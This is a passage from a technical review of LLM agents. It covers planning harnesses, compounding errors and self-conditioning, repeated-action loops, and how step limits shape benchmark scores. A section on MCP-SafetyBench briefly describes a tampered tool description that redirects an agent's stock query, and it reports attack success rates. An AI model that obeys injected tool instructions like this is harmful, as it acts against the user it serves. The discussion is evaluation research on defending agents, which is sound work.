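The control shows that the 20-step limit does not fully explain RP-ReAct's lead with this model. It does not show how much 100 steps would help across the full benchmark, because ReAct did not retry the questions that both systems had failed. Some of the measured gain may also be luck, since the model's output is partly random and a second attempt can succeed without using the extra steps.

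The result may not hold for other models either. On the easy Yelp questions, ReAct scored 15% with gpt-oss-20b but 71% with the smaller Qwen3-14B, so gpt-oss-20b seems to have performed unusually poorly in this setup.

The control also does not rule out that shorter contexts, rather than planning, produced some of the remaining lead. RP-ReAct keeps tool errors away from the planner, and its executor receives only the first 100 tokens of a long table, with the rest saved in a variable. A ReAct agent with 100 steps accumulates its whole history in one context.

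### Following a supplied plan

When an agent fails with its own plan, the fault could lie in the plan or in how the agent carried it out. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, separated these causes by supplying the agent with plans. They had language models write two plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. They gave the models the correct answers, with instructions not to reveal them, and checked the plans by hand. A ReAct agent running on GPT-4o then had to submit an answer to each step of a plan before receiving the next.

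Both the better and the worse plan in a pair often worked better than no plan. Balepur and colleagues then read 100 failed runs in which the agent or human volunteers followed the least helpful plans. Most of the failures came from carrying out correct steps badly. Much of the difficulty therefore remains even with a good plan. These plans were probably better than an agent's own, since their writers knew the answers.

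It was also hard to tell in advance which plan would help. Six reward models, which developers train to score responses the way people would, picked the plan that worked better for the agent in only 35% to 43% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. In 2026, Oota and colleagues had a language model rate the plans of agents in ALFWorld, and the correlation between a plan's rating and success on the task was never above 0.19.

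In one of Balepur and colleagues' examples, the question was which country the sport played by the Auckland Aces comes from. Most volunteers preferred a plan that looked this up with a single search, but when one of them tried it, the search returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the search in two, and everyone who used it got the answer. Volunteers could not have seen the first plan's flaw by reading it, because the flaw was in how the plan interacted with the search engine.

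### When early plans help and when they hurt

Planning before acting works best when the planner already has all the information it needs. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles about stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds, in which the rules and starting state are fully known and every action has a predictable effect. GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it reasoned and then wrote out a whole plan, but 40% as a ReAct agent. The other three models, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0, also did worse with ReAct.

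The step limit was not the cause, since only 0.6% of the ReAct runs on solvable tasks ran out of steps. An agent could have requested the full description in four calls, written the same plan and executed it. Instead, the agents usually acted without checking the current state, and about two-thirds of the runs ended when the agent attempted an impossible action. In this test, a single impossible action ends the run, whereas many real tools would return an error and let the agent try again.

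Full plans written in advance almost never worked in Choi and colleagues' household tasks, in which the planner cannot know where things are. An observation can contradict the plan at any point, and a harness without replanning cannot use that observation to change the plan.

An agent can also complete every step of its plan without achieving the goal. In Oota and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, agents that revised their plans as they went completed every planned step in every run, yet failed 34% to 45% of the tasks. Agents with a hierarchy of subgoals completed their full plan in only 30% to 41% of runs but succeeded on 60% to 84% of tasks, so many of them must have reached the goal with planned steps left. Completing the plan is therefore a poor stopping rule, and the agent needs to check whether it has reached the goal.

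On easy tasks, planning can simply add work. Molinari and Ciravegna saw their planner reload databases and start unnecessary checks on tasks that plain ReAct answered directly.

Rewriting the plan too often has a cost of its own. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, express the trade-off as a comparison between a new plan p′ and the existing plan p in context c. Replanning is worthwhile when

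E[V(c, p′) − V(c, p)] > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

V is the expected future reward from following a plan. Planning takes computation and time, and it can do harm through instability, as when the agent keeps switching between subgoals or retracing its path. This harm grows as the agent replans more often and shrinks as its plans get better.

Paglieri and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B plan at different fixed intervals in two simulated environments, a graph to explore and a survival game. Planning every few steps worked better than planning at every step or never. Rawat and colleagues' Pre-Act rewrites its plan at every step and still beat ReAct, but they did not test less frequent rewriting. Their customer-service conversations may also leave less room for an agent to wander.

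### Models trained to reason

A model trained to reason can plan before its first action without a separate planning stage. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues left such models out of their study because they already do internally some of what planning prompts are meant to elicit. But the 2025 reasoning models still benefited from explicit planning. Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 16 points from ReAcTree. With Pre-Act, a Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 matched the reference action in 50% of customer-service turns, up from 32% with ReAct.

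Oota and colleagues provide a broader comparison on 2026 models, all with thinking switched on. They compared plain ReAct, ReAct with a written plan in its context, and three harnesses that enforce a plan. One follows a fixed plan, one revises the plan after each step, and one hands subgoals to separate workers. These are the success rates:

| Benchmark and model | ReAct | Plan in context | Fixed plan | Revised plan | Subgoals |
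|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44% | 48% | 56% | 63% | 84% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 54% | 54% | 55% | 66% | 71% |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | 11% | 15% | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38% | 36% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 18% | 22% | 30% | 24% | 33% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemma-4-26B | 13% | 13% | 25% | 17% | 29% |
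| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46% | 47% | 37% | 39% | 54% |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 34% | 36% | 32% | 40% |
| WebArena, Gemma-4-26B | 32% | 30% | 29% | 36% | 38% |

Putting a plan in the context made little difference. Across four benchmarks, the fourth being Mind2Web, it raised the score in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in the other six, never by more than 4.4 points. For coding tasks, one possible reason is that models already learned a plan in training. Liu and colleagues found that some models follow much of the standard bug-fixing sequence without being instructed to.

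Enforced subgoals did better than plain ReAct in ten of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were DeepSeek and Qwen on Mind2Web, where neither model scored above 6% with any method. Oota and colleagues also tried a harness that runs about three different plans from the start and has a judge pick the best run. It reached 92% on ALFWorld with DeepSeek. Some of the improvement comes from having several attempts, but on ALFWorld and WebArena the harness still beat the best of three ReAct runs, chosen by the same judge, by 12 to 38 points.

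Explicit planning still helped these models, provided the harness enforced it. It is less clear how much of the gain came from planning. Every run was limited to 24 environment steps, and Oota and colleagues did not test whether ReAct would catch up if given more steps. Their harness also dropped the model's earlier reasoning from the context by default, so a plain ReAct agent could not reread a plan it had made while thinking. That may have put ReAct at a disadvantage, although restoring a plan to the context did little to help. All three models are fairly small or inexpensive open models, and a stronger model might keep track of its subgoals without a harness.

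## How errors accumulate over many steps

A long task gives an agent many chances to make a mistake. How fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer depends on whether the chance of an error at each step stays the same throughout a run and whether the agent can repair its errors. The simplest model assumes a constant chance of error and no repair.

### The simplest model

Suppose a task requires n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, whatever happened before. If it can't repair an error, it succeeds only when every step is right, which has probability pⁿ. To find the length at which the success rate falls to s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

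n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this gives 0.693 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is roughly −(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task that the model can complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in single-step accuracy can therefore make much longer tasks possible. An improvement from 99% to 99.5%, for example, barely changes the score on a single-step test but doubles the achievable task length. They also show that neither of the formula's assumptions holds exactly.

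### How a model's errors affect its next step

To measure accuracy over many steps, Sinha and colleagues gave models a prompt containing a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Because the model is given both the words and their numbers, it only has to execute the steps, without planning them or relying on its own knowledge.

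In one experiment, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters ran without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give a 50% chance, so its accuracy must have dropped after the near-perfect start. Larger models lasted for more turns.

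The drop in accuracy could come from the length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even with an error-free history, so length does some harm. It fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this further drop self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because models learn in training to produce likely continuations of their context, and a history full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

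Larger models still did worse when their history contained errors. This was true of Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have over 200 billion parameters and were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history.

Thinking did stop earlier errors from causing new ones on this task. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. But the score for each turn counts only whether the model updated the total correctly, even if it started from a wrong total, so the result doesn't show whether the model would correct earlier errors.

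Thinking also let models do more in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than six numbers when it answered directly, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176, with at least 80% accuracy. These are 2025 models, so current limits may be different.

Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic tasks, where the correctness of a step is often a matter of judgement. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of the GAIA failures, 33% of the WebShop failures and 48% of the ALFWorld failures. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a related effect in question answering, where wrong answers in the context lowered performance by 10% to 62%, depending on the model, and more wrong answers lowered it further.

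A single p also hides differences between kinds of step. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to increase a counter, do a small sum and flag any code it had seen before. It never got the counter wrong in 8,000 steps, but its chance of a first error in flagging codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, as it had to remember more codes over longer distances.

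The counter was accurate, but when Serval added 10 to it partway through, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message included the last correct value, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.

### Repeated-action loops

An agent can also repeat an action that has already failed or that no longer produces anything new. Yao and colleagues saw this in 2022, and it still happens. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call with the same arguments and result as an earlier one. A repeated call that returns something new doesn't count, since rechecking a page can be sensible.

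*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an ALFWorld task in which an agent had to put a cooled tomato in a microwave. The agent ran on Jev, a fast model that scores the available actions without writing any reasoning. Jev put the tomato in the microwave without cooling it first, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave until it reached the 100-step limit. In another run, the harness detected the repetition at step 27 and let a reasoning model choose the next two actions. That model opened the microwave and took the tomato out, and Jev finished the task at step 34.

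How often agents loop depends on the model and the definition of a loop. Chen and colleagues measured looping on CodeGym, a set of coding problems turned into tool-use tasks. With the full history in context, Qwen3-8B looped at least once in 29% of tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 34%. Qwen3-8B's rate rose to 57% when the harness summarised older steps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted only identical calls on three or more consecutive turns as loops, and found them in 12.4% of one unnamed model's runs.

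The strongest models seem to get out of any loops they enter, at least on easier tasks. Yu and colleagues ran seven reasoning models as ordinary ReAct agents on 134 ALFWorld tasks. Five of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, solved every task within 100 steps. Jev alone solved 78%.

Runs with loops fail more often. On CodeGym with summarised histories, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of runs with a loop and 12% of those without. But an agent may start looping because it is already lost. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid repeating itself, its loop rate fell from 57% to 6%, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The same training raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%, so loops apparently kept the larger model from solving some tasks it could otherwise solve.

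Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied why very small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, repeat failed calls. When a model chose among four actions, its probability of choosing the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement made little difference. Having the text of the call in the context, where the model could copy it, accounted for 83% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not help, but replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

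Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B repeated its latest completed call in 3% of samples when the record of that call was in the context, and in 49% when they deleted the record. This is compatible with Gumaan's result, though it seems to conflict with it, because Gumaan studied failed calls and found that copying weakens as models grow. An agent needs to know what it has done, but one built on a small model may copy the record instead of learning from it.

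Clearing the context after a failed attempt may not stop an agent from repeating its mistake. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) recommends this remedy based on data from SWE-bench Verified, where 81.2% of tasks succeeded within three attempts, compared with the 98.6% that independent attempts would give. Yang attributes the gap to failed attempts that stay in the context and contaminate later ones, though tasks of unequal difficulty could produce the same gap. In Gumaan's tests, however, deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common. Those models always chose the most probable next word, so restoring the earlier context led them to make the same mistake again.

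### Noticing and repairing errors

Agents repair many of their errors without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 trajectories of agents using computers and websites, and the agents repaired 725 (52%) of them. In one case, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed a step later, and reopened the airline's site to continue.

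On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 66%. Half of the repairs took two steps or fewer, but the slowest took 78. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a weaker model, later repaired only 19% of its erroneous steps on two tool-use benchmarks, as judged by another model.

Repairing only some errors did not help much. Among trajectories with errors, agents completed 60% of tasks when they had repaired every error, 18% when they had repaired some and 21% when they had repaired none. Tasks on which an agent repairs every error are probably easier in other ways too, so the repairs may not explain the whole difference. The figures still fit the idea behind pⁿ that one remaining error can make a task fail.

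Duan and colleagues also found that after repairing an error, agents repaired 76% of later errors of the same type and 48% of those of other types. Past errors may therefore help an agent that has seen how to fix them, unlike the uncorrected errors in Sinha and colleagues' task. Alternatively, some types of error may be easier to repair every time.

An agent often has evidence of an error and doesn't act on it. In 72% of the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

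In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues reduced self-conditioning by showing the model only its most recent turns. But an agent's errors can also change files, databases and bookings, and removing the errors from the agent's history does not undo those changes.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this by freezing agents that had saved a wrong value partway through filling a grid. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over for up to 24 steps. These are the average shares of the next few entries that they got right:

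| Change to the history | Entries right |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Added a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Added a note identifying the error and the correct value | 66% |
| Rewrote the error as if the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |

The last two histories both contained the correct value, but the rewritten one included no sign that the saved value was still wrong. Most runs used all 24 steps, so some of the difference may be due to repairs that the models did not have enough steps to finish.

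### What success rates on longer tasks show

Self-conditioning should make failure more likely as a run continues, while repair should make failures less damaging. Researchers have looked for the combined effect in data from METR, an organisation that measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human work is the same however far it has come. The success rate on a task of t minutes is then

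S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. This is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance at one day's work has a 25% chance at two. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

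The constant-hazard model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured lengths were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts the 80% length at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% length across language models, so success falls faster on short tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts.

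In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard rate. A new analysis had fitted the data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull, whose parameter k is 1 when the hazard rate is constant and below 1 when it falls. The fitted k was around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With k below 1, agents would do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones.

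But a curve can have this shape even if the hazard never falls within any task. Suppose half of all tasks give an agent a 90% chance of surviving each hour and the other half give it 10%. The average success rate is 50% on one-hour tasks and 41% on two-hour tasks, since (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41. The second hour looks much safer than the first only because most runs that survive the first hour are on the easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success curves of the kind fitted to METR's data can't rule out a constant or rising hazard within each task, unless they are so steep that only a rising hazard fits.

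Running the same task more than once shows whether the hazard changes during the task. With a constant hazard, the chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding once at an equally demanding two-hour task. If the hazard falls during a task, the single long run is more likely to succeed than the two short ones, because failure is less likely in its second hour than in the first hour of a new run, and if the hazard rises, the long run is less likely to succeed.

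Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, including o3 and GPT-5, the hazard appeared to rise. This result is less clear in the newer release, where it disappears when the analysis excludes tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured.

The test assumes, among other things, that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A rising hazard could result from compounding errors or from tasks becoming harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. Researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths to distinguish these explanations.

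### When extra steps help

In pⁿ, n is the number of steps the task requires, so raising the step limit doesn't change it. A higher limit lets an unfinished run continue, which gives the agent more chances to repair errors as well as to make them.

A small extension of the model includes both. Let q be the share of runs that are currently free of errors. At each step, a run without errors goes wrong with probability e, and a run with an error gets repaired with probability r. One more step then changes q by

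r(1 − q) − eq

Another step increases the share of runs on track, q, when q is below r/(e + r), where e is the chance that a step throws a run off track and r is the chance that it repairs one. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.02, the threshold is two-thirds, so another step would improve the results if half the runs were on track and worsen them if 80% were. Without repair, r is zero and every extra step lowers q, as in pⁿ, where p = 1 − e.

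In real agents, e and r change during a task. Self-conditioning raises e as errors build up, and r falls to almost zero while an agent is stuck in a loop. An agent that stops when it has finished can't go on to spoil a correct result. Some errors are also irreversible. On two benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' experiments, brief help from a reasoning model after Jev began to loop worked almost as well as using the reasoning model throughout. On a cooking game with irreversible actions, brief help scored 10 points lower than full use, probably because it sometimes came after the agent had ruined the meal. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of a higher step limit for each agent and type of task.

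## What a step limit does to results

The effect of a step limit is easiest to work out when the agent does not know about it. The agent then behaves the same way whatever the limit is, and the harness cuts off any run that has not finished by the limit.

### The limit as a cut-off

Let T be the number of steps a run would need to succeed if there were no limit, with T = ∞ for a run that would never succeed. If the harness scores every run it cuts off as a failure, the success rate at limit h is

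S(h) = P(T ≤ h)

A higher limit can add successes but never remove any, so S(h) cannot fall as h rises. How far it can still rise depends on U(h), the share of runs that the harness cuts off at h. Runs that ended before the limit would have ended the same way under a higher one, so for any higher limit h′

S(h) ≤ S(h′) ≤ S(h) + U(h)

If 50% of runs succeed and the harness cuts off another 10% at the step limit, raising the limit cannot take the success rate above 60%. The share of runs cut off is therefore the most that a higher limit could add to the success rate.

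Two invented agents, each run on the same 100 tasks, show why the choice of limit matters for comparisons:

| Step limit | Solved by agent A | Solved by agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 30 | B by 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 40 | A by 5 |
| 15 | 55 | 42 | A by 13 |
| 30 | 60 | 42 | A by 18 |

Agent B solves more tasks than agent A at a limit of 5 steps, but A overtakes it somewhere between 5 and 10 steps. B is quick but soon runs out of tasks it can solve, while A starts slowly, perhaps because it explores first. With a limit of 5, B solves 30 of the 42 tasks it can solve within 30 steps, while A solves only 20 of its 60. Each ranking is correct at its own step limit. B is the better choice for someone limited to five steps per task, but a leaderboard with that limit would be misleading for everyone else.

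Longer runs can succeed less often even when a longer step limit raises the overall success rate. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), which covers a family of computer-use agents with a cap of 100 steps, success peaks among fairly short runs and then declines steadily as runs get longer. (The very shortest runs also tend to fail, because the agent answers too early.) Harder tasks take more steps, so this decline does not mean that a lower cap would help. Agent A has the same pattern. By step 10 it solves 25 of the 80 tasks still open after step 5, but by step 30 it solves only 5 of the 45 still open after step 15. The later steps yield little, but a limit of 15 would lose those 5 tasks.

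### Where the curve flattens

In 2022, Yao and colleagues limited their ReAct agent to 7 steps on HotpotQA and 5 on FEVER because they found that more steps did not improve its results. Only 0.84% of the runs with correct answers on HotpotQA, and 1.33% on FEVER, used every step. The last step therefore contributed about 0.2 points of the agent's 27.4% score on HotpotQA and 0.8 points of its 60.9% score on FEVER. The model, PaLM-540B, tended to repeat itself, which may explain why runs that did not find the answer quickly rarely found it at all.

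Newer models can use more steps, but on many benchmarks their curves flatten too. *WorldBench* (2026), a set of 1,600 agent tasks spread over eight combinations of language and place, includes full reruns at five different caps:

| Step limit | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.4 | 27.3 | 21.6 |
| 20 | 47.1 | 36.2 | 31.5 |
| 30 | 49.2 | 38.6 | 34.6 |
| 40 | 49.6 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
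| 50 | 49.5 | 39.5 | 36.0 |

All three models gained at least 10 points between 10 and 30 steps, and less than 2 points after that. The agents mostly spent the extra steps on repeated inspections and edits that achieved nothing.

Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EpiBench*, found the same pattern at smaller limits. Each of their 102 episodes is a chain of questions about figures and tables in scientific papers, and the agent succeeds only if it answers every question correctly. When they raised the limit from 5 to 10 tool calls, success rates rose and far fewer episodes failed because the agent ran out of steps. Raising it from 10 to 15 made almost no difference. They conclude that, beyond a moderate limit, agents fail because they cannot match up and reuse the evidence they have found.

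The benchmark's design probably contributes to that plateau. When the last question of an episode tests memory, Dong and colleagues switch off the agent's tools, so a higher limit on tool calls can help there only through evidence the agent collected earlier. GPT-5.2 answered 88% of the earlier questions correctly but only 59% of the final ones, and success rose substantially when agents could also use tools on the final question. An agent that keeps its tools throughout might benefit more from a limit of 15.

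Raising the limit may not help even when many runs exhaust their steps, since U(h) is only a ceiling on the possible gain. In *SCOPE* (2025), a baseline agent hit its step limit 255 times. With 50% more steps, it hit the new limit 250 times, and its GAIA score went from 32.7% to 33.1%. The SCOPE method, which rewrites an agent's prompt in response to its past errors, cut the limit hits to 139 and raised the score to 57.0%. The baseline agent was running out of steps because it repeated its mistakes. Similarly, the ReAct runs that Molinari and Ciravegna restarted with 100 steps still followed a wrong path.

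But sometimes the limit does hold an agent back. *Odysseys* (2026) consists of long web tasks, such as collecting details of clinical trials and compiling them in a document. With 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 44% of 200 tasks perfectly (the paper gives both 44.5% and a count of 86, which is 43%). With 200 steps, it completed 153, or 76.5%. Another 29 runs hit the new limit, so unlimited steps could have raised the score to at most 91%. In the largest group of remaining errors, the agent browsed thoroughly but never wrote the required document, a problem that more steps may not fix.

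The number of steps at which results level off depends on the task. A limit of 10 was ample for EpiBench's questions, but 100 was far too low for Odysseys. The number also depends on the model, since a better model may make use of steps that a weaker one wastes.

### The same limit for different models

Benchmarks usually give every model the same limit, which seems fair. Whether it is fair depends on how many steps each model tends to use. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of software engineering tasks in codebases unfamiliar to the agents, models with similar scores differed enormously in this respect:

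| Model | Score | Median steps | Middle half of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | 160 | 128–205 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 33 | 26–44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | 127 | 94–166 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | 73 | 55–93 |

A limit of 100 steps would have barely affected GPT-6 Astra but cut off at least three-quarters of Claude Opus 5.5's runs. If those runs had scored zero, Opus would have scored at most 25, more than 40 points below its current score and perhaps below Grok 4.6. Within each model, the number of steps in a run was almost unrelated to its score, so Opus's long runs were not simply the ones that failed.

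*CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that use a computer, provides a real case. The harness counted a round as failed if the model used up its 20 steps. That happened in 3.3% of rounds for Claude Sonnet 5 and in 40.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. These are the pass rates over 600 rounds as the limit rose:

| Step limit | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.8% | 20.3% |
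| 30 | 20.7% | 26.0% |
| 40 | 21.3% | 27.2% |

At 20 steps Sonnet leads by three rounds out of 600, which is effectively a tie. At 30 steps Gemini leads by more than five points. The inequality above predicts Sonnet's flat score, because few of its rounds ran out of steps and it had little to gain. Gemini could have gained up to 40.7 points but gained 6.9, so only about one in six of its rounds that ran out of steps was close to success. The limit affected Gemini 3.5 Flash even more, accounting for 91.9% of its failures, compared with 51.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so its score at 20 steps is a poor measure of what it could do with more.

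The limit comfortably fit the reference solutions, which took about 10 steps on average and 18 at most. Such a limit can still be tight for a model that checks its work or takes small steps.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of limits in *SceneActBench*. They tested ten models, one of them at two reasoning settings, on five kinds of task in Blender, a 3D modelling program. The agents had to reproduce scenes from pictures, and a program compared the final scene with the correct geometry. The researchers then scored each run at checkpoints from 10 to 150 steps. Over that range, overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points, depending on the configuration, and the ranking of the configurations changed.

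Most of the improvement came from a few abilities. In the Camera task, where the agent has to work out where a picture was taken from, the average gain was 51.3 points, though gains ranged from 15.7 to 79.2 across configurations. In Reconstruction, where the agent has to build the furniture itself, gains were only 2.7 to 8.8 points. The gains probably differ because an agent can improve a camera position by rendering the view, comparing it with the picture and adjusting, but more attempts do not help much if it cannot model a convincing chair.

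At the official Camera limit of 30 steps, the eleven configurations average 26.9 points. Since scores cannot be negative, a gain of 51.3 means that they average at least 51.3 at 150 steps. The published Camera scores therefore measure how fast the models converge as much as how accurately they can eventually place a camera.

Across all configurations, those that used more of their step budget tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.68). In the main results, Claude Opus 4.6 used 83% of the available steps and GPT 5.4 at medium reasoning used 33%, yet they scored almost the same, at 48.9 and 48.7. These comparisons are between models, so they don't show how a single model's score would change if it had more or fewer steps.

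### Can a longer limit lower the score?

In the cut-off model, S(h) never falls. One of the few published tables in which it does comes from Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-SafetyBench*. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard way of connecting models to tools, and each task in this benchmark contains an attack on that connection. In one, a tampered tool description changes a request about Johnson & Johnson's stock into one about Tesla's. Zong and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on the financial tasks with four different limits, and recorded both whether it completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. The counts below are the whole numbers that match their percentages:

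| Step limit | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.53% (13 of 53) | 47.17% (25 of 53) |
| 15 | 30.19% (16 of 53) | 48.08% (25 of 52) |
| 20 | 30.19% (16 of 53) | 45.28% (24 of 53) |
| 30 | 24.53% (13 of 53) | 45.28% (24 of 53) |

Zong and colleagues suggest that 10 steps are too few for proper planning, and that 30 can trigger redundant reasoning that makes performance worse. A later cut-off alone would not explain worse performance at 30 steps. If GPT-4.1 did not know its limit, its first 20 steps should have been the same, apart from chance, whether the limit was 20 or 30, and a task it finished by step 20 would count in both cases.

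Chance is enough to explain the drop from 16 to 13. The difference is three tasks, and the benchmark runs its models at a temperature of 1.0, so the same prompt can produce different runs. The evidence for a real drop would be strongest if three tasks changed from success to failure and none changed the other way. Even then, if each change were equally likely to go in either direction, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. Any other set of changes with the same totals would be weaker evidence.

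In the paper's main results, GPT-4.1 completed 12 financial tasks at a limit of 20 steps, compared with 16 out of the same total in the table above. This gap of four tasks at the same nominal limit is larger than the three-task gap between 20 and 30 steps. The two tests may have used different numbers of tool servers, which would matter because in another test the model completed 13 tasks with two servers and 16 with four. Either way, a difference of three tasks is too small to show that a long limit hurts results. It is also too small to show that 15 steps are better than 10, although the cut-off model does predict an improvement from 10 to 15.

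*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) shows how a single run can make a step limit seem to affect results. Two models attempted 30 problems with limits of 25, 50 and 150 steps and two token caps, and each combination ran three times. In the first round, Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 21 problems at the baseline of 50 steps, its lowest result in any setting, but it solved 27 in both repeats of the baseline. A move to different servers between the runs may explain part of the change. gpt-oss-120b solved 27 to 29 problems in every run at every limit.

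In MCP-SafetyBench, the number of successful attacks barely changes with the step limit, differing by one between the shortest limit and the longest. This is a little surprising, because Zong and colleagues attribute the high rate of successful attacks on financial tasks partly to long trajectories, which give an attack more opportunities. Many of the attacks are in tool descriptions, which the model reads before its first action, so a longer run may not add much exposure. Few runs may also have lasted beyond 10 steps, in which case comparing the limits could not have revealed an effect.

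Zong and colleagues also compared ReAct with a plan-and-execute agent. ReAct completed 32.8% of tasks and plan-and-execute completed 25.9%. Attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time against ReAct and 49.8% against plan-and-execute. Neither difference is statistically significant. For task completion, p = 0.21, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five if the two designs were equally good. The results are too scattered to show that the design makes no difference. The standard deviation was 14.6 points for plan-and-execute, and a true advantage of several points for either design would fit the data.

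A longer limit can also make results worse. If the harness grades the environment's final state, an agent that has already done the job can keep working and spoil it. Something like this may have happened in SceneActBench's Articulated task, in which the agent reproduces the motion of a door or drawer. One configuration lost 3.0 points when the limit rose from 10 to 150 steps, though one run per case is weak evidence here too. The other possibility is that the agent knows the limit and works differently because of it.

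### Rescoring a long run and rerunning with a short limit

Researchers can measure the effect of a step limit by running the agent again at each limit, as in WorldBench, or by letting it run for a long time and scoring earlier checkpoints, as Zhao and colleagues did. Scoring checkpoints takes less compute. It also avoids the problem that makes the MCP-SafetyBench table hard to interpret, because every score comes from the same run, so a difference between step 20 and step 30 cannot be due to chance variation between runs.

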